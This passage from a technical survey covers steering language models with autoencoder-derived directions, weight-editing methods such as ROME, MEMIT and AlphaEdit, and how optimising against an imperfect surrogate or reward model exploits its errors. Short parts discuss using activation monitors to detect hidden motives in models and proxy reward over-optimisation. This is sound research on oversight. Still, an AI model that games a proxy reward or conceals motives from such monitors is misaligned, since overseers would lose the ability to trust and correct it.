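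It is also unclear how much the description of the activation contributes. Directions built from different solutions had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, whereas directions built from five paraphrases of the replacement paragraph had an average similarity of only 0.754. The wording of the edit therefore mattered more than which activations V described. Vitenko didn't test whether R alone would produce an equally good direction from two handwritten texts.

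### What carries over to larger models

Vitenko makes separate claims about transferring the direction and transferring the autoencoder. To transfer the direction, Vitenko fits an affine map between the two models, as Bello and colleagues did, but applies it to N without the offset. Steering the large model then requires only the mapped vector and a strength. The table gives results on 400 MATH questions and 128 competition problems, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

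| Qwen3 model | α | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Tokens saved, competition | Accuracy, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The direction seems to carry over, since random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer. The mapped N also saved more tokens than a difference of average activations computed in the larger model itself. The savings were 31.9% against 26.7% on the 8B model, and 30.2% against 25.9% on the 30B model.

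The similar savings across sizes are less impressive, because Vitenko tuned the strength α on each target model, using separate development questions. Among the strengths that kept accuracy within a point and didn't produce too many runaway answers, Vitenko chose the one whose saving was closest to the small model's. So the direction came from the small model, but finding the strength required running the large one. The best strength doesn't vary with model size in any simple way, and a wrong guess can produce many runaway answers. At α = 2, the 235B model reached its token limit on 39% of attempts at the competition problems.

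The small losses on MATH may also give too favourable a picture, because the three larger models already solved at least 97.8% of those questions. On the competition problems, every model lost accuracy. Some checks are useful there, and N doesn't distinguish them from the rest. When Vitenko rebuilt the direction using only checks that had left a correct answer unchanged, the result was almost identical to the directions built from useful checks or from all checks.

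Transferring the autoencoder worked only partly. Vitenko read a large model by mapping its activations into the small model's space, having the small model's autoencoder describe them in text and rebuild them, and mapping the result back. These reconstructions explained 0.33 of the variance on the 8B model and 0.39 on the 30B model, compared with 0.63 on the 1.7B model's own activations. Most of the loss came from the text step, since mapping there and back without a description explained 0.58 and 0.69 of the variance.

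Even these figures overstate how much the descriptions reveal about the larger model. When Vitenko started from the small model's activation on the same text, the method rebuilt the large model's activation almost as well (0.32 and 0.37). Starting from the large model's own activation therefore added only about 0.01 or 0.02. The descriptions mostly covered the text that both models had read, and they barely reflected differences in how likely the two models were to express doubt next (rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19).

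Someone choosing a surrogate by reconstruction accuracy would probably have rejected this autoencoder. Even on the 1.7B model, it explained only 30% of the variance in activations from written reasoning, the kind N came from. N can still work because it is built from differences. If R makes the same error on tᵢ and tᵢ′, the error cancels, and averaging over 35 breaks can reduce the remaining error.

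### Does the description have to be true?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. In its hypothetical example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. R may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, would hardly change the reconstruction score. If the second part does improve the score, it does so by bringing the reconstructed vector closer to the original, which it can do whether or not it is true.

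*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this experimentally. Its control run, an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with the usual training, explained 0.70 of the variance. An otherwise identical run, in which Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the first stage, reached 0.68. A Claude model judged only 0.7% of that autoencoder's claims to be true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the control. Reinforcement learning had lowered the control's figure from 21%. The false descriptions still quoted the end of the text correctly, which may have been enough for R to reconstruct the activations. An autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, reached 0.67.

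These were small autoencoders. The one for Opus 4.6 did better: 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model is trying to do, which can't be checked against a transcript.

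The best reply is to use the autoencoder to steer the network. One can edit the disputed clause, reconstruct the activations from the original and edited descriptions, add the difference to the real network's activations, and check whether the network behaves as the edited clause implies. Šekrst and Geld recommend this test themselves. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score was never evidence for the clause. If it does, the network's behaviour can provide evidence for or against the clause, which the score can't.

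This reply is mostly sufficient for designing interventions, because a designer needs the edit to have the predicted effect, and Vitenko's test of single edits checks that. Passing the test doesn't show what the state means, however. Šekrst and Geld point out that, in the experiment with odd numbers, the steering vector may have acted like an additional instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model would then give more odd answers whether or not the original description had correctly identified a belief about rewards.

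The distinction matters more when people use descriptions to detect hidden motives, because they may have no result to check the description against. Someone who steers with an edited description can at least measure whether the behaviour changes as intended. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants tools for detecting hidden motives because its newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may then catch fewer problems, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

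## What happens when weights are edited using a simplified model of how facts are stored?

Unlike a steering vector, a weight edit stays in place for every later prompt, so its designer also has to predict how it will affect prompts unrelated to the edited fact. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, base this prediction on a very simple surrogate that treats part of an MLP as a memory of paired vectors.

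### A layer as a memory

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream into neuron activations k. The second, W, turns k into the MLP's output, Wk. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They call k a key and Wk its value. On their account, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the tower, and the value holds the facts the network has stored about it, including that it is in Seattle. Attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the sentence.

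Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes a new value v* for the tower's key k*, with as little change as possible for other keys. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. ROME solves

minimise ‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖² subject to (W + ΔW)k* = v*

Nobody has a list of everything a network knows, but the solution needs only the matrix C = KKᵀ, the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. They assume that W is already the best least-squares fit to the old pairs. The edit then raises the total error by exactly ‖ΔW K‖², the squared disturbance to the old keys. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, gives

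ΔW C = Λ k*ᵀ, so ΔW = Λ k*ᵀC⁻¹

Write r = v* − Wk* for the change the edit should make. The constraint says that ΔW k* = r, which fixes Λ, and the update is

ΔW = r · (k*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Meng and colleagues compute both k* and v* using the real network. To get k*, they run it on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and average the resulting keys. To get v*, they use gradient descent through the whole network to find an MLP output that makes the network predict "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the network's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.

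The surrogate is therefore barely needed to predict the edit's effect on the edited prompt, because the search for v* has already tested that on the network. The surrogate is used to determine how the change spreads to everything else. Part of this calculation is exact, because W is a matrix and so ΔW k is the immediate change in the MLP's output for any key k. The rest assumes that the sampled keys represent everything worth preserving, and that a small squared disturbance at this layer does little harm in later layers.

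### Where the edit leaks

For any other key k, the update adds a multiple of the same vector r:

ΔW k = r · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction is the size of the change at k relative to the change at the edited key k*. Suppose keys have two coordinates, C = diag(1, 0.01), and k* = (1, 0.1). Then k*ᵀC⁻¹ = (1, 10), and the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. For the key (1, 0), the fraction is 1/2, so its value changes half as much as the edited fact's. The key (0, 1) points in a direction that is rare in the sample. Its fraction is 10/2 = 5, so its value changes five times as much as the edited fact's.

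Without C, a plain update along k* would have given these keys shares of about 0.99 and 0.1. Using the covariance halves the common key's share and makes the rare key's share about fifty times as large. If about one sampled key in a hundred is (0, 1) and the rest are (1, 0), this lowers the average squared disturbance over the sample. The rare keys add 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 to that average, and the common ones add about as much. Inputs missing from the sample don't count toward it, however badly the edit disturbs them.

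Single edits usually do limited damage. Meng and colleagues tested ROME edits to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on CounterFact, a set of false facts they wrote for testing edits. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers shouldn't change, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 83.0% of cases before editing and 78.9% afterwards.

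### Storing many facts at once

ROME's constraint allows one new fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with a second squared error, so that many new pairs can compete with the old ones. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the wanted changes, MEMIT's update is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C is now the average of kkᵀ over the sample, and λ sets the weight of old facts against new ones. For a single fact, this reduces to ROME's update with λ added to the denominator. The edit is weaker, but it leaks in the same proportions.

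MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It edits them in order and reruns the network after each one, so edits to later layers can make up for what earlier edits missed. After 10,000 simultaneous edits with real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, GPT-J gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. The test of unrelated facts is weak, though. According to the ROME paper, zsRE draws them from a very large pool, while edits mostly leak into closely related subjects.

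### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the network no longer gave the answer, then restored the original activations at one place and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. On average over many facts, restoring activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and ROME edits also generalised best there.

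If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly through its MLP layers, then edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

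These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for rephrased prompts, for effects on neighbouring subjects, and for a second network and dataset. Hase and colleagues also tried to make the editing task more like tracing, for example by erasing or strengthening the original fact instead of replacing it. Across all these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

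One explanation they offer is that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others have written. They find this surprising, since reordering a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. They also suggest that tracing shows where information passes during a run, while an editor needs to know where a change will have the best effect. On this view, the tracing score accurately measures the effect of restoring an activation, but people used it to predict the effect of editing weights. Dhawan found a similar problem in the fly vision model when estimates for zeroing a connection were used in place of estimates for replacing it with its average.

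### Thousands of edits in a row

People want to edit the same network repeatedly as new facts arrive. C describes the original network's keys and doesn't include facts added by earlier edits, so ROME's formula doesn't protect those facts. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily as MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, though the network forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of general abilities to repeated edits gradually distorting the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most.

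*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) prevents changes to the layer's outputs for the sampled keys instead of penalising them. It multiplies the update by a matrix P that removes every direction the sampled keys use, leaving only the null space, so that ΔW P K = 0. The formula also includes the keys of earlier edits to protect those edits. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys vary along it, is below 0.01.

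In the two-coordinate example, suppose the cutoff falls between the two eigenvalues, so that the update can act only on the second coordinate. The key (1, 0) then receives none of the edit. But the edited key's second coordinate is only 0.1, so storing the new fact in full means that the key (0, 1) receives 1/0.1 = 10 times the edit. This example is extreme, because real keys have thousands of coordinates and may lie much further into the null space, and AlphaEdit also penalises large updates. Even so, the protection covers only what the sample contained.

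After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On neighbouring subjects, however, AlphaEdit reduced the share of correct preferences from 89.5% to 67.9%, even though it comes with a proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged. MEMIT reduced that share to 51.6%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, all four networks they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether it recovered or the evaluation was at fault. Llama-3-8B's score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The network also became worse at telling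 harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, where the edited network ranked the new answer above the old one only 45% of the time. Gemma 2 normalises an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this normalisation breaks the method's assumption that a change in the weights carries through linearly. If they are right, the surrogate omits a normalisation step that this network has.

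### What has improved

MEMIT copes much better with 10,000 facts at once than with the same facts one by one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that the difference is avoidable. For each new pair k and v, they update the current weights W by

ΔW = λ₁ (v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

where A combines the covariance of the sampled keys with the keys of all edits so far, including the new one, and λ₁ is the weight on new facts. The term v − Wk subtracts whatever earlier edits have already contributed. If the keys and targets always come from the original network, the weights after every step are the same as if all the edits had been made together. Strictly, this holds for one layer, or for several layers edited independently.

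Liu and colleagues also prove limits on how large the edited matrix can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that only add the old keys to C, and stays constant for their method. The proof assumes that keys and wanted changes stay bounded, but this fails when a network is close to collapse. The table gives their results, in percentages, for Qwen3-8B edited one fact at a time.

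| | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, edited prompt | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| New answer, rephrased prompt | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Original answer, other subjects | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

In the same study, ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000 single edits, so this is a large improvement in stability. It is less clear that the edits are precise, because the scores for other subjects are low from the start, and we can't tell how much the first 1,000 edits changed without the unedited network's score on the same test.

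Other recent methods also last longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several successful editors share a normalisation step that keeps their updates small and nearly at right angles to one another, and that removing it causes immediate collapse. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) computes its null space from the network's own weights, so it doesn't need a sample of earlier knowledge. Repeated edits to one subject are still difficult. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method designed for them scored 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

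### What edited networks write

Most of these scores compare probabilities or check a few tokens. Many tests also use teacher forcing, feeding the network the correct answer as it goes, so that a mistake in one token can't affect the next. These tests ignore anything beyond the length of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited networks answer freely and had a language model grade the answers. On questions that the networks had got wrong before editing, the average success rate over six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Two methods that add separate memory modules lowered this average. On Llama-2-7B, ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

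Much of the drop in success came from what the network wrote after the correct answer. On Llama-3-8B, when the prompt was just the question, ROME's success rate was 95.4% if the graders saw only as many tokens as the correct answer has, and 47.8% if the output ran until the network stopped on its own. One edited network repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The way ROME and MEMIT choose their targets may contribute to this, since the search rewards a high probability for the new answer regardless of what the network writes next.

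After 1,000 edits in a row with either method, the model answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method exceeded 30% accuracy on Llama-3-8B with any batch size. These low scores matter for the method of Liu and colleagues because it aims to match the batch result, and its success rate measures only whether the target answer gets the highest probability.

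The evidence on how AlphaEdit affects free text generation is unclear. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited networks produced incoherent text, and traced part of the problem to a fault in the published text-generation code. Replacing that code fixed the output of unedited networks but not of edited ones. *HiEdit* (2026), whose method chooses different layers for each edit, gives examples of correct, fluent answers from Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits, where AlphaEdit and other methods often produced garbage or the old answer. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

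Changing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it, which researchers call ripple effects. An edit made with ROME doesn't reliably carry over even to the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Some change of this kind should follow from the edit, but the network made up the details.

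The memory account doesn't distinguish damage from the changes to related facts that should follow an edit, because ‖ΔW K‖² penalises any change in the output for an old key. Retrieving facts from documents avoids the need to store them in the weights. *MIRAGE* (2026) retrieves documents at each step of a question that combines several facts, some of them changed. On Llama-2-7B, it answered more of these questions correctly than MEMIT did.

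## Why does optimisation seek out a surrogate's errors?

Picking the intervention with the best predicted effect favours interventions whose effects the surrogate overestimates. Suppose there are 100 candidates, all with a real effect of 1, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen candidate has a predicted effect of about 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, although its real effect is 1.

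Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The proof is short. Let k be the candidate with the highest prediction and m the one that is really best. Then

f(k) − f̂(k) ≤ f(k) − f̂(m) ≤ f(m) − f̂(m)

The first step holds because k has the highest prediction, and the second because m has the largest real effect. If the surrogate is right on average for every candidate, the right-hand side averages zero, so the transfer gap of the chosen candidate, f̂(k) − f(k), averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the chosen candidate always has the largest real effect.

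The curse gets worse as the number of candidates grows, though slowly. The largest error averages 0.85 standard deviations for three candidates, 2.0 for 30 and 3.9 for 10,000. Real differences between candidates make the curse milder. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart (the original paper gave 0.22), and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. When the values are 1 apart, people choose the best option 73% of the time, so forecasts can be inflated on average even when the choice is usually right.

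### Correcting the forecast

If the real effects vary, a high prediction is partly good news and partly error. Suppose the real effects are normal with mean m and variance τ², and the surrogate adds an independent normal error with variance σ². The most probable real effect f, given the prediction f̂, minimises

(f − m)²/τ² + (f̂ − f)²/σ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = m + w(f̂ − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

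For normal distributions this is also the average real effect given the prediction. The correction shrinks each prediction towards the mean. In the first example τ is 0, so w is 0 and the corrected forecast is 1 for every candidate. If τ is 0.5, the same as σ, then w is one half. The best of 100 predictions then averages 2.77, and its corrected forecast averages 1.89, which matches the average real effect of the chosen intervention. The best real effect among the 100 averages about 2.25, but the surrogate is still useful for choosing because 1.89 is well above the mean of 1.

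Shrinking does not change the ranking when σ is the same for every candidate, but when σ varies it can change which candidate ranks first. With τ = 0.5 and m = 1 again, a strong intervention with a prediction of 3 and σ = 1 has a corrected forecast of 1.4, while a milder one with a prediction of 2 and σ = 0.25 has 1.8.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of m, τ and σ. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that people usually assume too wide a spread of true values, which makes w too large and leaves some of the bias. A designer can estimate all three by running the real network on a random sample of candidates. The same article describes choosing with one estimate and forecasting with a second, independent one, which requires no assumption about the spread. For interventions, that means measuring the winner again on fresh prompts. Reusing the measurements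 that picked the winner brings back the curse even without a surrogate. Ameisen and colleagues probably overstated the effects of their patches somewhat in this way, by reporting the best of several end layers. Mudd and colleagues (2025) apply shrinkage to this problem in large online experiments.

### A guarantee that depends on the largest error

There is a reassuring result for surrogates that are accurate everywhere. Suppose |f̂(u) − f(u)| ≤ ε for every intervention u in the search region. Let û be the intervention with the highest prediction and u* the one with the largest real effect. Then

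f(û) ≥ f̂(û) − ε ≥ f̂(u*) − ε ≥ f(u*) − 2ε

If the surrogate's prediction is within ε of the real effect for every intervention, the chosen intervention is within 2ε of the best, however extensive the search. No smaller bound holds in general. If ε is 0.1, an intervention with a real effect of 1.0 and another with 0.8 could both have a predicted effect of 0.9, so the predictions would not distinguish them.

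Trusting an intervention found by searching a surrogate requires a limit on the surrogate's largest error in the region searched, but people usually report its average error on a test set. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right about all but one in 10,000 interventions, and overestimates those by 10. Its average error is 0.001, and a test on 1,000 random interventions finds no error about 90% of the time. A search over a million candidates will almost certainly choose one of the overestimated interventions, unless the candidates' real effects differ by as much as 10.

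Better learning methods can't always solve this problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs by Balkanski and coauthors about problems that are easy to optimise and easy to learn, in the sense that a moderate number of samples gives a small average error. One proof concerns convex functions with values between 0 and 1, which standard methods minimise efficiently when they can query the function. It shows that no algorithm that sees only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a value much less than 1/2 above the minimum, whatever distribution the samples come from. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the coordinates, and the samples reveal most of the grouping but not the part needed to find the minimum. These are worst cases, constructed to be hard, and real networks may be easier.

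Qian and colleagues also prove something more encouraging, that accuracy along the optimiser's own path is enough for several standard algorithms. The proof of the 2ε bound already hints at this, because it uses the surrogate at only two points:

f(u*) − f(û) ≤ gap(û) − gap(u*)

where gap is the transfer gap. A designer can measure the first gap by running û in the real network. The second is out of reach, since nobody knows u*, but it does harm only if the surrogate underrates the best intervention. Measurements are therefore worth more at the points a search visits than at random ones.

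### Small errors with steep slopes

Many searches follow the surrogate's gradient, and a surrogate with accurate values can have a terrible gradient. Suppose the real effect is f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, and the surrogate is

f̂(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The error is never more than 0.01, but its slope is 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −10 to 10, while the true slope is always 1. A search that compares values over the whole interval ends within 0.02 of the best effect, as the bound guarantees. Gradient ascent from x = 0.5 with small steps stops at a nearby local maximum of the surrogate, less than 0.007 away, where the real effect is about 0.5. The bound doesn't cover this case because gradient ascent never reaches the surrogate's global maximum.

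A surrogate can also have large errors and still lead to the right intervention. For example, one that adds 5 to every effect has a perfect gradient, so only its forecast is wrong. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hoang and colleagues (2025) proved that the difference between the surrogate's gradient and the real one limits how badly a gradient-based search can do. The resulting method takes pairs of measured points and trains the surrogate so that its gradient, averaged along the line between them, accounts for the difference in their measured values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that average depends only on f̂ at the two ends, so the ripple above would barely change the loss unless the pairs were very close together. Jacobian matching, which Olah tried on transcoders, compares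 slopes directly, but it needs access to the real network's derivatives.

A surrogate's gradient is much less reliable in high dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Suppose the real effect has a slope of 1 along one direction and 0 along every direction orthogonal to it, and the surrogate's slope in each dimension has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. For any direction chosen in advance, the predicted slope is wrong by only about 0.1. But the errors together form a vector of length about 0.1 × √2,304 = 4.8, and the surrogate's gradient, which is the true gradient plus that vector, has length about √(1 + 4.8²) = 4.9. The surrogate therefore predicts a slope of 4.9 along its own gradient, where the real slope is about 1/4.9, or 0.2. This is the optimiser's curse again, but with a continuum of directions to choose from instead of 100 candidates.

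### The search changes the data

A search also moves the interventions away from those the surrogate was trained on. Engineers who design proteins, materials or robots from a fixed set of past experiments have studied this problem for years as offline model-based optimisation. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, calls the resulting failure objective hacking. The search reaches regions without data, where the surrogate can be badly wrong, and settles where the error makes the predicted outcome look better than the real one.

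One can calculate part of the effect by assuming that a search picks u with probability proportional to exp(λf̂(u)) instead of always taking the top candidate. A higher λ means a harder search. If f̂ = f + e, this factor splits into exp(λf)·exp(λe). Multiplying a normal density for the error e, with mean 0 and variance σ², by exp(λe) gives another normal density with mean λσ². With σ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the average error of the chosen interventions is 1, even though it is 0 for interventions drawn at random. A held-out test set drawn like the training data would show no bias. The calculation also assumes that σ is the same everywhere, but it usually grows with distance from the data.

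Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The relationship between an input and its real outcome stays fixed, but the new inputs come from a distribution that depends on the training data. In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs differ from the old ones but are independent of them. In feedback covariate shift, a training measurement that is too high by chance raises the surrogate's predictions for similar inputs, and the search then selects those inputs. This applies to the effect model of Chalnev and colleagues, because noise in its training measurements also affects the steering vectors designed with it.

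### Training the surrogate to be pessimistic

One defence is to lower the surrogate's predictions wherever a search would end up. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this during training. They start from recorded designs, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and minimise

½·(average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data) + γ·(average f̂ at the end points − average f̂ on the data)

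The first part is ordinary regression on the recorded scores y. The second part penalises high predictions at the points the search reaches, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The final search takes 50 steps, as in training, so it stays roughly where training has penalised high predictions. A limit on step size serves a similar purpose without retraining. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a strong enough penalty, the surrogate doesn't overestimate scores at the end points on average.

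With an ordinary surrogate, more gradient steps first improved the real score and then made it worse. Choosing the right moment to stop required the real scores, which a designer in this setting doesn't have. The conservative surrogate held its gains for much longer. The table shows the median real score of the 128 designs that each method proposed, averaged over eight trials.

| Task | Best in the data | Ordinary surrogate | Lowest of several surrogates | Conservative surrogate |
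|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Ant-like robot body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| Dog-like robot body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |

The controller task is the closest to weight editing, since each design is a list of 5,126 neural network weights. With every method, its typical designs scored far below the best recorded one, though the conservative surrogate's came closest. On the last two tasks, pessimism made the results worse, because the ordinary surrogate's extrapolations were good enough to use. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how fast the errors grow, which may not be clear from the training data. Trabucco and colleagues also report the best score from each set of 128 designs, and these scores look much better. The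 ordinary surrogate's best controller design, for example, scored 1.035. But finding the best design requires measuring all 128, so much of that success is due to the real tests.

### Intervals that allow for the search

Fannjiang and colleagues leave the surrogate alone and put an honest interval around its prediction. Their method extends conformal prediction, which turns past errors into intervals with a guaranteed success rate. To decide whether a value y belongs in the 90% interval for a designed protein, it takes these steps:

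1. Pretend that y is the measured value and add the designed protein to the data.
2. For each protein, fit the surrogate to all the others and record its error on the one left out.
3. Weight each error by how much likelier the search is to pick that protein than the original sampling was. The search's preferences come from the surrogate fitted without that protein.
4. Keep y if the designed protein's error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile.

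Recorded proteins get more weight if they resemble those the search picks. If the designed protein alone carries more than a tenth of the total weight, every y passes, so the interval includes all possible values. This is the right result when the data contain no information about such a design.

The main experiment used a dataset with the measured brightness of all 8,192 combinations of 13 changes to a fluorescent protein, so the true value of every design was known. Fannjiang and colleagues trained models on 96, 192 or 384 random proteins and sampled designs in proportion to exp(λf̂), with λ from 0 to 6. For blue fluorescence, the intervals contained the measured value between about 90% and 92.4% of the time, consistent with their 90% guarantee. The intervals widened as λ rose, and with 96 training proteins and λ = 4, many already spanned the whole range of brightness in the dataset.

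For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, so a designer looking only at predictions would have kept increasing λ. But uncertainty rose faster, and beyond λ = 2 a shrinking share of designs had their whole interval above the brightness of a natural starting protein.

The guarantee has conditions that steering doesn't automatically meet. The designer must know how likely the search was to pick each candidate, and the original sampling must have been able to produce any candidate the search could pick. An algorithm that always returns the single best vector in a continuous space meets neither condition, so the designer would have to randomise the search. The 90% figure is also an average over repeated experiments. If the designer generates many designs and keeps the one with the most attractive interval, the curse applies to the intervals too.

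### When more optimisation makes things worse

In the simple model with normal errors, searching harder yields a smaller gain than predicted but never makes the real effect worse. If the real effects have variance τ² and are independent of the errors, the average real effect rises by λτ² while the predicted effect rises by λ(τ² + σ²). Experiments on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges, show a different pattern.

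The standard measurement is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the "gold" judge, trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, and optimised a language model against the proxies. Distance was d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. The gold score followed

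best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero by d = α/β. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Past the peak, the proxy's score went on rising while the gold score fell. Larger proxies and more training data generally made the fall less severe.

In the normal model, KL is λ²(τ² + σ²)/2, so the real gain is proportional to d and the curve is a straight line. Something else must therefore cause the bend, such as errors that grow as the answers become stranger, or a few very large errors. A designer who has seen only the rising part of the curve can't tell from the proxy where the peak is.

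Later work has changed the remedies for over-optimisation more than the explanation of it. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and either used the lowest score as the objective or penalised disagreement between the models. This nearly eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-n sampling and reduced it for reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such groups reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because all the models can share an error. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. None of these studies chose steering vectors or weight edits, so the constants don't carry over to those interventions, and the curves may not either.

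### Steering along a probe's gradient

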